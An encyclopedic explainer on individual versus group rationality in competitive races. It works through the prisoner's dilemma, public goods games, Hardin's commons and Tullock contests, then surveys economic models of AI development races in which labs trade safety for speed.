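# Individual and group rationality in races: when each actor's best move harms everyone

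## Best responses, equilibrium and two standards of rationality

A race is a contest in which effort or speed raises a competitor's chance of a prize and harms the others. For example, fishing boats compete for a limited catch, trading firms buy faster connections to an exchange, states add to their arsenals, and companies hurry to build more capable AI. In some races, but not all, each competitor does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all held back. Philosophers and economists describe this as a conflict between individual and group rationality. Their standard model of it is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game from 1950. Whether competitors who press ahead in such races are rational is still disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what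 others choose.

### A game with four outcomes

A game has actors, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each combination of choices serves each actor's aims. In a race between two competitors, A and B, each can cooperate, by holding back as a common rule would require, or defect, by pressing ahead regardless. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, and nobody can hold either to a promise. In Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues' *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, the economist John Harsanyi credits the mathematician John Nash with separating games in which players can make enforceable agreements from "non-cooperative" games in which they cannot. The race between A and B is non-cooperative, even if the two are on excellent terms, because they cannot make enforceable agreements.

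Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 34, B gets 66 |
| **A defects** | A gets 66, B gets 34 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. T is the temptation to defect alone (66), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (60), P is the punishment for mutual defection (50), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (34).

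An actor's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the others' choices. If B cooperates, A gets 60 by cooperating and 66 by defecting, so defecting gains A 6. If B defects, A gets 34 by cooperating and 50 by defecting, so defecting gains A 16. Defecting is therefore A's best response to whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant choice. The game is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for B as well.

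Because defection is dominant, A does not need to predict what B will do. Suppose A believes that B will cooperate with probability q. Defecting then brings A an average of 66q + 50(1 − q), cooperating brings 60q + 34(1 − q), and the difference is 16 − 10q. That difference is 16 when A is sure B will defect, 6 when A is sure B will cooperate, and positive for every q in between. A needs to know only its own payoffs, not B's. The calculation assumes that q stays the same whichever choice A makes, and much of the argument about the prisoner's dilemma depends on that assumption.

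Actors in such games can defect for gain as well as out of fear, which is the explanation people often give. In *Prisoners of Reason*, a critical history of game theory, Amadae (2015) contrasts an actor who would gladly cooperate if assured that the other would, and defects only for fear of cooperating alone, with the actor of orthodox game theory, who defects even when the other side's cooperation is guaranteed. In the race between A and B, a guarantee that B will cooperate would remove A's risk of losing 16 points by cooperating against a defector. A could still gain 6 points by defecting against a cooperator, which is enough reason to defect for an actor who cares only about the payoffs.

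### Equilibrium, and why it can be bad for everyone

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, put the condition formally. Write s for the whole combination of choices, pᵢ(s) for actor i's payoff from it, and (s; rᵢ) for the same combination with i's choice replaced by rᵢ. Then s is an equilibrium if, for every actor i and every alternative rᵢ,

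pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ).

Nash proved that every game with finitely many actors and choices has at least one equilibrium if actors can randomise among their choices. He also pointed out that no equilibrium can include a dominated choice, meaning one that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. An actor could always gain by switching to that alternative.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, because it is the only outcome where neither actor can gain by switching alone. From mutual cooperation, either actor gains 6 by switching to defection. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 16 by switching. From mutual defection, an actor who switches to cooperation reduces their own payoff from 50 to 34.

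The equilibrium test does not compare an outcome with those that several actors could reach by changing together. For that comparison, economists ask whether an outcome is Pareto-inferior, meaning that another available outcome is better for at least one actor and worse for none. Mutual defection, at 50 each, is Pareto-inferior to mutual cooperation, at 60 each. None of the other three outcomes is Pareto-inferior. Any move away from mutual cooperation leaves someone worse off, and any move away from an outcome with a lone defector leaves that defector worse off, because no other outcome gives them as much as 66. The game's only equilibrium, mutual defection, is therefore also its only Pareto-inferior outcome.

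Actors can each play a best response and all end up worse off, because a best response is only locally optimal: it is the best one actor can do while everyone else stays put. Suppose A and B both cooperate at first. If A switches to defection, A gains 6 and B loses 26. If B then switches too, B gains 16 and A loses 16. Each actor gained from its own move but ends 10 points down because of the other's move, which its own calculation did not include. Getting back is harder, since the first to return to cooperation loses 16 unless the other returns as well, even though both would gain by returning together.

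An equilibrium is also not a recommendation. Harold Kuhn, who chaired the Nobel seminar, pointed to two interpretations of equilibrium that Nash gave in his dissertation and published nowhere else. In one, a "rational" prediction of how rational players will act has to be an equilibrium. In the other, which Nash called the "mass action" interpretation, members of large populations learn from experience which choices work well, and nobody has to reason the game through. Races plausibly involve some of both. A firm may have learned that its slower rivals lose business without ever drawing up a payoff table.

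### The prisoner's dilemma

The exact numbers matter less than their order. Any two-actor game of this kind with T above R, R above P, and P above S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is dominant because T is above R and P is above S, and mutual defection is worse for both actors than mutual cooperation because R is above P. Other orders give other games, such as the stag hunt and chicken, in which neither choice is dominant.

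According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the pattern occurs in ordinary trade as well as in contests. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Either would be happiest with both caps. Each can hand over a cap or keep it, and each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, so they miss a swap that both wanted. Markets work because they have ways around this, such as handing over the goods and the money at the same moment.

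The trap can arise even when only one actor has a dominant choice. If B's temptation payoff is 55 instead of 66, with all other payoffs unchanged, B prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, since 60 beats 55. But defecting is still dominant for A. If B knows this and expects A to defect, B's best response is to defect too and get 50 instead of 34. Both then get 50, as before.

When players have more than two choices, mutual defection can be the only equilibrium even if defecting is not the best response to every move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such a game, with a third option called "neither". Competitors in a race usually pick from a range of speeds, and the lack of a dominant speed does not show that they can settle on a good one.

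Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that studied military strategy. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to find out whether real players would reach the equilibrium. They seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash's equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

The mathematician Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, added the story of the prisoners a little later. He was on leave at Stanford that spring, working in the psychology department because of a shortage of offices. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a psychologist asked what he was working on and invited him to give a seminar. Tucker made up the story for it. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells and offer each the same terms. In the version that Amadae uses, if only one confesses, that prisoner goes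 free and the other serves ten years; if both confess, each serves five; if both stay silent, each serves one. Confessing is defecting, and it shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does.

Tucker's handout, which Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Kuhn told the Nobel seminar that Tucker invented the dilemma itself, but the RAND experiment came first, so it seems fairer to credit Tucker with the story.

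Nash's dissertation, which Princeton accepted that same May, also contains a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, as the second of six short examples. Nash recorded that the solution is for both players to defect, for −1 each, but did not remark that both could have had 1 by cooperating. Raiffa later suggested that economists had probably known for a long time that choices of this kind could leave everyone worse off, in which case what changed in 1950 was how much attention the problem received.

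### Individual and group rationality

Individual rationality means choosing what best serves one's own aims, given one's beliefs. In the race between A and B, defecting meets that standard on the usual account, because it brings more for every value of q. A set of actors fails the standard of group rationality when their choices together produce an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. A and B fail it when both defect and get 50 each. This standard applies only to the joint outcome, so failing it doesn't imply that A and B form a further agent that should have known better, or settle who, if anyone, is at fault.

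Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, applies the philosopher Derek Parfit's term "directly collectively self-defeating" to self-interest. Everyone can have all the relevant information, follow self-interest correctly, and still end up worse off, by the measure of self-interest, than if they had all followed some other strategy that they could have identified beforehand. Both philosophers accept that self-interest has this defect. Parfit held that no plausible moral theory could have it, but Budolfson argues that morality sometimes does.

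Some writers use group rationality in a stronger sense, meaning that the actors should bring about the largest total payoff. The two meanings are easy to confuse in the example because mutual cooperation meets both standards and mutual defection meets neither. They differ on the lopsided outcomes. The total is 120 for mutual cooperation and 100 for each of the other outcomes, so by the total standard 66 and 34 is as bad as 50 and 50. By the Pareto standard there is nothing wrong with 66 and 34, because any change would leave the defector worse off. It may seem strange to ignore the lost 20 points, but the Pareto standard tests only whether everyone could have done better.

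The readings differ more when the temptation payoff, T, is large. If T rises to 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one actor exploiting the other now yields 134 in total, against 120 when both cooperate. Anyone who wants the largest total must then prefer exploitation. Mutual cooperation also stops being Pareto-optimal once the actors may randomise. If each independently cooperates with probability 0.7, each can expect about 62, compared with a certain 60 from mutual cooperation. If a coin toss decides which of them defects, each can expect 67. To exclude such cases, some theorists require that R be at least the average of T and S. In the original example that average is 50 and R is 60, so taking turns exploiting each other would leave both actors worse off than cooperating.

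Adding payoffs also assumes that a point to A is worth the same as a point to B. The Pareto reading needs no such exchange rate, and Nash thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume one even in games where the players can make binding agreements. The Pareto reading is weaker, but it suits races better, because competitors who care nothing for each other can dismiss a low total much more easily than the fact that each has done worse by its own measure than it could have.

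### Selfishness is not required

Payoffs measure how well an outcome serves an actor's aims, and those aims can be generous. In a case of Parfit's, two parents who cannot communicate must each choose between securing a benefit for their own child and enabling the other parent to give the other child a somewhat larger one. Suppose the smaller benefit is worth 3 and the larger 4. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who looks after their own child adds 3 to what that child receives. If both parents do this, each child gets 3, when each would have got 4 if both had helped the other parent. This happens even though neither parent wants anything for themselves. Two charities with different causes, or two governments each sincerely protecting its own citizens, can end up in the same situation.

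Amadae objects that the theory does not cover every kind of motive. It scores outcomes, so in her view it cannot accommodate someone who keeps a promise because it is a promise, or who cares how a result comes about as well as what it is. A defender can reply that such a person has different payoffs and is therefore playing a different game. This reply preserves the argument for defecting, but the argument then applies only if the payoffs in the table match what the competitors actually care about, which is an empirical question. A table of profits or prison terms may not match.

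The trap requires the actors to have different aims. When one actor defects alone, it gets its best payoff, T, and the other gets its worst, S, which could not happen if both ranked every outcome the same way. Suppose A and B both came to care only about the sum of the original payoffs. Defecting would no longer be dominant, because cooperating with a cooperator would give a total of 120 rather than 100. They could still get stuck in mutual defection, though. Against a defector, either choice gives a total of 100, so neither actor could improve the outcome alone, and mutual defection would remain an equilibrium.

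## Races among many actors: a private prize and shared damage

In a race between two, an actor needs to consider only whether its rival will cooperate. In a race among ten, anywhere from zero to nine of the others may cooperate, and the best response may change with the number. A larger field also spreads the harm from one defection over more victims. Whether that worsens the conflict between individual and group rationality depends on who gains and who bears the damage.

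### The public goods game

Economists usually study the many-person problem with the public goods game. Suppose ten actors each have 10 units and can either keep them or contribute them to a common fund. An organiser triples the fund and shares it equally among all ten, including those who contributed nothing. Each contribution of 10 becomes 30, of which 3 goes back to the contributor and 27 goes to the other nine.

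| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 6 | 21 | 28 |
| 9 | 30 | 37 |

Each actor ends with 30 if everyone contributes and 10 if nobody does. A lone defector gets 37, the 10 it kept plus 27 from the fund. Contributing costs 10 and returns 3 to the contributor, so keeping the money is better by 7 whatever the others do. Keeping it is therefore the dominant strategy, and in the only equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone ends with a third of what they could have had.

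The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Molander's 1992 definition of a severe many-person prisoner's dilemma, which has three conditions. Each additional cooperator must raise the payoffs of cooperators and defectors alike, defecting must yield more than cooperating however many others cooperate, and each additional cooperator must raise the total payoff. The game above meets all three. One more contributor adds 3 to everyone else's payoff, keeping the money is always worth 7 more than contributing it, and each contribution turns 10 into 30, which adds 20 to the total. The game would stop being a dilemma if the multiplier were below 1, since contributing would then destroy money, or above 10, since contributors would get back more than they paid in.

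### The smallest group that gains

Ice hockey players in the late 1960s mostly went without helmets, though many thought this foolish. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," one told *Newsweek*. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used the case to introduce either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. He defined k as the smallest number of people who can benefit by cooperating together even if everyone else defects.

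In the public goods game, k contributors get 3k each. Three would get 9 each, less than the 10 they could have kept, and four would get 12, so four is the smallest group that gains by contributing. The four may well resent the six who stay out and get 22 each, but they are still better off than if nobody had contributed. However, any one of the four could take its 10 back and end with 19, leaving the other three with 9 each, so they need an enforceable contract or some other way of holding each other to the agreement.

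Schelling also asked what happens to the people outside such a coalition. Once four have committed themselves, four of the remaining six could form a second coalition, which would raise their payoffs from 22 to 24 each. The last two would then get 34 each, but only 30 if they joined as well, so they would have no reason to join, even together. The first coalition can also be so large that a second is not worth forming. If seven actors commit themselves at the outset, the other three already get 31 each and would gain nothing by cooperating, singly or together.

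In some cases k depends on the size of the field and in others it doesn't, as Schelling shows by contrasting whaling with a lighthouse. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need enough payers to cover its cost, however many other ships use the light for free. Whalers who limit their catch gain only if few enough boats hunt without limit. Past some number of unrestrained boats, no group of whalers can benefit from restraint, however large the group, so an agreement that covers most of the fleet may achieve nothing.

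Merging actors into blocs can remove the dilemma. Suppose the ten contributors in the example belong to two organisations of five, each of which decides for all its members. A bloc that contributes pays 10 per member and gets back 15 per member from its own contributions, so contributing is now dominant. But Schelling shows that replacing a crowd of individuals with two equal blocs can also leave a prisoner's dilemma, or produce a game in which each bloc wants to match the other, or one in which each wants to do the opposite.

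### Does a larger group do worse?

Mancur Olson, another economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to act on their members' shared interest unless someone coerces the members or rewards contributors privately. Small groups are more likely to act. In what Olson called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the common good that it would provide the good without help from the others.

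In a public goods game with a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 10 produces 30 for the group, split equally among the actors. The contributor's share therefore shrinks as the number of actors grows. With two actors, the contributor gets back 15, so both contribute. With four, the contributor gets back only 7.5, and the dilemma appears. With ten the return is 3, and with a thousand it is 0.03.

That result depends on dividing a fixed benefit among more people, and many common goods do not work that way. A lighthouse, for example, is as bright for a hundred ships as for ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Brennan and Brooks that, in realistic cases, the temptation to defect grows with the number of players who already cooperate and does not depend on the total number. This is because each further contribution adds less value, but the contributor gives up as much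 as before.

Olson's claim can also fail when groups compete with one another. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) modelled groups that lobby for a prize. They found that larger groups are more effective, even if the winners must divide the prize, when the cost of lobbying rises at least as steeply as the square of the effort. One reason is that the same total effort then costs less when many people each do a little than when a few each do a lot. Where costs rise less steeply, larger groups can still do better if enough of the prize is a benefit that members can share without using it up.

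So the number of competitors alone does not determine how badly a race will go. A larger group makes a race worse by reducing the share of the consequences that each actor bears, or by increasing the number of others who bear the rest.

### Hardin's commons

Races suffer from too much effort, unlike the public goods game, where players make too little. This makes them more like the overgrazed pasture in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an extract from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article. Hardin took the example from an 1833 pamphlet. The pasture is open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another, and the other herdsmen reason the same way.

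With Hardin's numbers, an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and does damage of 1, shared among all the herdsmen, so the group breaks even. For a tragedy, the damage has to exceed the gain, as it presumably does once the pasture is crowded. Suppose the damage is 2 and there are ten herdsmen. An owner who adds an animal gains 1 and bears 0.2 of the damage, so he is 0.8 better off whatever the others do. When all ten add one, each gains 1, bears 2, and ends up 1 worse off than before.

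On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, Hardin's pasture meets none of Molander's conditions for a many-player prisoner's dilemma, though people often treat the commons as one. Cooperating means keeping one's animal off the grass. Once nearly everyone grazes and the pasture is ruined, keeping one more animal off improves nobody's payoff. Grazing on ruined land is also worth no more than staying away, so defecting has no advantage there. And an empty pasture feeds no one, so the total payoff is highest when some animals graze. The pasture is still a milder dilemma, because defecting is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better, yet everyone prefers the outcome where all cooperate to the one where all defect.

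The pasture also differs from the fund in that restraint by others increases the temptation to defect. In the public goods game, a defector gains 7 however many others contribute, but a herdsman gains more from sending his animal in when others hold back, because the grass is better. Rules strict enough to overcome that temptation may reduce grazing below the level that is best for the herdsmen, so they have to agree on how much grazing to allow as well as on limiting it.

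Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all". He later limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons" in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. The limit matters because his argument assumes that herdsmen decide separately and answer to nobody.

### A prize that only one can win

A herdsman gains from an extra animal even if his neighbours' animals thrive, whereas a competitor in a race for a prize gains from extra effort by reducing the others' chances of winning. If everyone doubles their effort, everyone's chances stay the same and the extra effort is wasted, even if the race does no other damage.

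The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests in 1980. It works like a raffle in which effort buys the tickets. There is a prize worth V, and each of n actors chooses an effort xᵢ, measured in the same units as the prize. An actor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort X, and everyone pays for their effort whether they win or lose. The expected payoff is therefore

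V·xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X² and costs 1. At a best response the gain just equals the cost, so V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. In the symmetric equilibrium every actor spends the same amount x, and X is nx. Substituting gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, or

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Two actors competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, or half the prize's value in total. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and so expects to gain 25. Ten actors spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 10, and so expects to gain only 1. As the number of actors grows, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

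The ten would do far better to agree on spending 1 each. Their odds would be the same, and each could expect 9. But if nine kept to the agreement, the tenth's best response would be to spend 21, which would give it a 70 percent chance of winning and an expected gain of 49.

Tullock's contest has no dominant choice. If the prize is 100 and the others spend Y in total, an actor's best response is to spend √(100Y) − Y. This is 21 when the others spend 9, rises to 25 when they spend 25, and falls to 9 when they spend 81. Once they spend 100 or more, the best response is to spend nothing. An actor therefore has to predict what the others will spend, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium is still worse for all of them than an agreement they could all have kept.

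Each actor who enters these contests still expects to gain V/n², which is small when there are many actors but always more than the zero they would get by staying out.

### A ruinous race that nobody gains by leaving

The outcome is worse when effort also causes damage. Take the same ten actors and the same prize of 100, and suppose that every unit of effort, whoever makes it, leaves each of the ten worse off by 1. The damage could be pollution or the risk of an accident that would hurt them all. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

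An additional unit of effort now costs an actor 2: the unit itself and 1 in damage to itself. Replacing the 1 in the earlier condition with 2 halves the equilibrium effort, from 9 to 4.5. The total is 45, so each actor suffers damage of 45. Its expected payoff is

10 − 4.5 − 45 = −39.5.

Every competitor would be better off if the prize had never existed. But an actor that drops out while the others continue saves only 4.5 in effort and 4.5 in damage, and loses a chance of winning worth 10. It still suffers 40.5 in damage from the others' effort, so it ends at −40.5, which is 1 worse than staying in.

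Increasing the harm per unit of effort would not change that comparison, because at equilibrium staying in always beats dropping out alone by V/n², which is 1 here. When effort does more harm, each actor puts in less, cutting back just enough that competing remains worthwhile. Each actor ignores the harm to others, even though its 4.5 units of effort impose a total loss of 40.5 on the other nine.

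In this example, the number of actors matters in a second way. Each unit of effort does 1 of damage to the actor who makes it, however many actors compete, so the incentive to hold back does not weaken in a larger field, contrary to what Olson's argument would suggest. But each unit harms more actors in a larger field. With only two competitors, each would end 12.5 ahead, while with three, each would end about 11 behind.

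In a Nash equilibrium, no actor can gain by leaving the race alone. Two who left together would gain, ending at −36 each, if the other eight kept spending the same amount. But with fewer rivals, each of the eight would find it worthwhile to spend more. If those who remain respond this way, at least six actors must leave together to gain, and even six barely do. They end at −37.5 each, while the four who keep racing end at about −22. Schelling's k, the smallest number who gain by leaving together, therefore rises from two to six. Each of the six could also gain about 1.8 by rejoining the race, so they would need a way to hold one another to the agreement.

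### An early model of an AI race

In the invented race, the winner keeps the prize even when damage occurs. In models of AI development, a disaster usually destroys the prize too, so even a selfish competitor has a stronger reason to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how careful competitors would still be in a race to build the first powerful AI.

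In their model, n teams each have a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by cutting safety. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

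Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Teams take more care when capability counts for more (a high μ) and less care when they are more hostile or more numerous.

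The paper also covers races in which teams know only their own capability, and races in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The five ignorant teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, knowing that this creates a 60 percent risk of disaster. Each has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, so its expected payoff at that risk is 0.08. If all five chose full safety, each would have the same chance of finishing first and an expected payoff of 0.2.

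More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities generally adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead, and only a leader with a wide margin can be careful without losing the lead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability. With private knowledge, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be a weak and therefore reckless team. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

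Later work suggests that the claim about information is less general. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states that trade safety against speed in adopting a dangerous military technology. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on how far apart those capabilities turn out to be, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

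The 2013 model is deliberately simple. Only the winner's safety matters in it, so a losing team can be reckless without hurting anyone. Teams give up only safety to go faster. The model also leaves out time, so it cannot show how much sooner a racing industry would finish than a coordinated one.

### More firms with the same resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each additional team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead considered what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. They found that when more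 firms divide the pool, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

They also found a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI, and above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda's explanation, given to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The ten actors at −39.5 are in the same position.

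In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on which side of the cutoff the industry is on, so a cap on computing power would not necessarily make development safer. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources may make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on safety as well as on speed.

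### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

A racing firm has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. It bears only part of the hazard it creates, and by speeding up it can take the prize from another firm. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated the weight of each reason in a model with three AI labs.

The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research accumulates with time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more knowledge of how to control it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are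 more likely to win it.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff. Racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months, and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would put in 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months, and face a 5.8 percent probability. They would still make progress because their total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

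To see what drives the gap, suppose a lab considers one more month of delay. Gan calls the resulting reduction in hazard the value of a month, and asks how large it must be before the lab accepts the delay. Under the common rule it needs only to match the monthly discount rate r, since the only cost of waiting is that the gains come later. For a lab racing against N − 1 others, it must reach

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

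The factor N appears in the first term because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds. The second term represents the contest, where π is the prize's share of all the value at stake and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With Gan's values, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile for a hazard reduction of 0.25 percent, whereas a racing lab requires 8.3 percent. Of that 8.3 percent, about 0.75 percentage points come from discounting and the hazard the lab doesn't count, and 7.5 come from the contest.

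It would be wrong to conclude that the contest causes nine-tenths of the danger. The two forces multiply each other, so the share of each depends on which one Gan removes first. The invented ten-actor race shows why. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of effort, effort would fall from 45 to zero, and the contest would seem to explain everything. If the actors instead kept the contest but counted the damage to all ten, effort would fall from 45 to about 8, leaving the contest to explain only 18 percent. Gan's results vary in the same way:

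| | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe probability under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

None of this is a forecast, and several of the most striking numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and chose the value of κ that would make racing labs settle on that share. From these inputs, the model calculates how much a common rule would slow a race of that speed and danger, and which incentives would have to change.

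The comparison also depends on those assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the uncounted hazard alone would push labs beyond a 50 percent share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for a broader question than the risk during a full-speed race. The common rule is also best only for the labs, because it leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. If the rule could delay completion by no more than 12 months, the best common share would still leave a 47 percent chance of disaster.

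Adding labs increases the risk in this model too, even though each brings its own computing power. Two racing labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent risk. Four or five labs devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. Gan obtains these figures by dividing a fixed total hazard among the labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, but individual labs may slow down.

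Publishing research findings could remove both incentives. If every lab released its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others together. In the model, the labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, so they keep part of their head start. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model omits.

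If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. A voluntary pledge by every lab would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore expects no slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, because it leaves labs free to choose their speed.

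The models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. In the ten-actor race, rivals speed up when someone leaves. The Harris School reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to more caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's labs also choose their research shares only once, while the firms in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh can change pace as the race goes on.

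## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game a race is

Whether competitors in a race are forced to defect depends on the payoffs. In the running example they are, because T is above R and P is above S. If only one of these comparisons were reversed, neither choice would be dominant. If both were reversed, each competitor would do best to hold back whatever the other did. People who agree that a race is dangerous can still disagree about both comparisons, and much of the argument about AI races is over them.

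### Stag hunt and chicken

The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the version used in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), an article on why states that want peace still arm, a group of men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less, and then the others get nothing. Catching the stag together is everyone's first choice, so nobody gains by leaving if the others will stay. But a hunter who expects someone else to leave should leave too. R is therefore above T, and P is above S. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where everyone defects.

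In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses, but a crash is the worst result for both. T is higher than R, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but S is higher than P, so the best response to a defector is to cooperate, which here means swerving. If the drivers don't randomise, the only equilibria are the two in which one defects and the other cooperates.

In a stag hunt, a player wants to convince the others that he will cooperate, while in chicken he wants to convince the other player that he won't. Jervis lists some ways to do this in chicken, such as making commitments and pretending not to understand the situation.

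### One model, three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a simple model that can produce more than one of these games. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control of the AI, and war between great powers.

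Treating the baseline pace as cooperation, the expected payoffs are:

R = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting gives the two comparisons that matter:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in its odds of being first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If the other country is holding back, the accelerating country must weigh this gain against c. If the other country is already accelerating, both will bear c anyway, so c doesn't affect the choice. Acceleration is therefore dominant if the gain exceeds c. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

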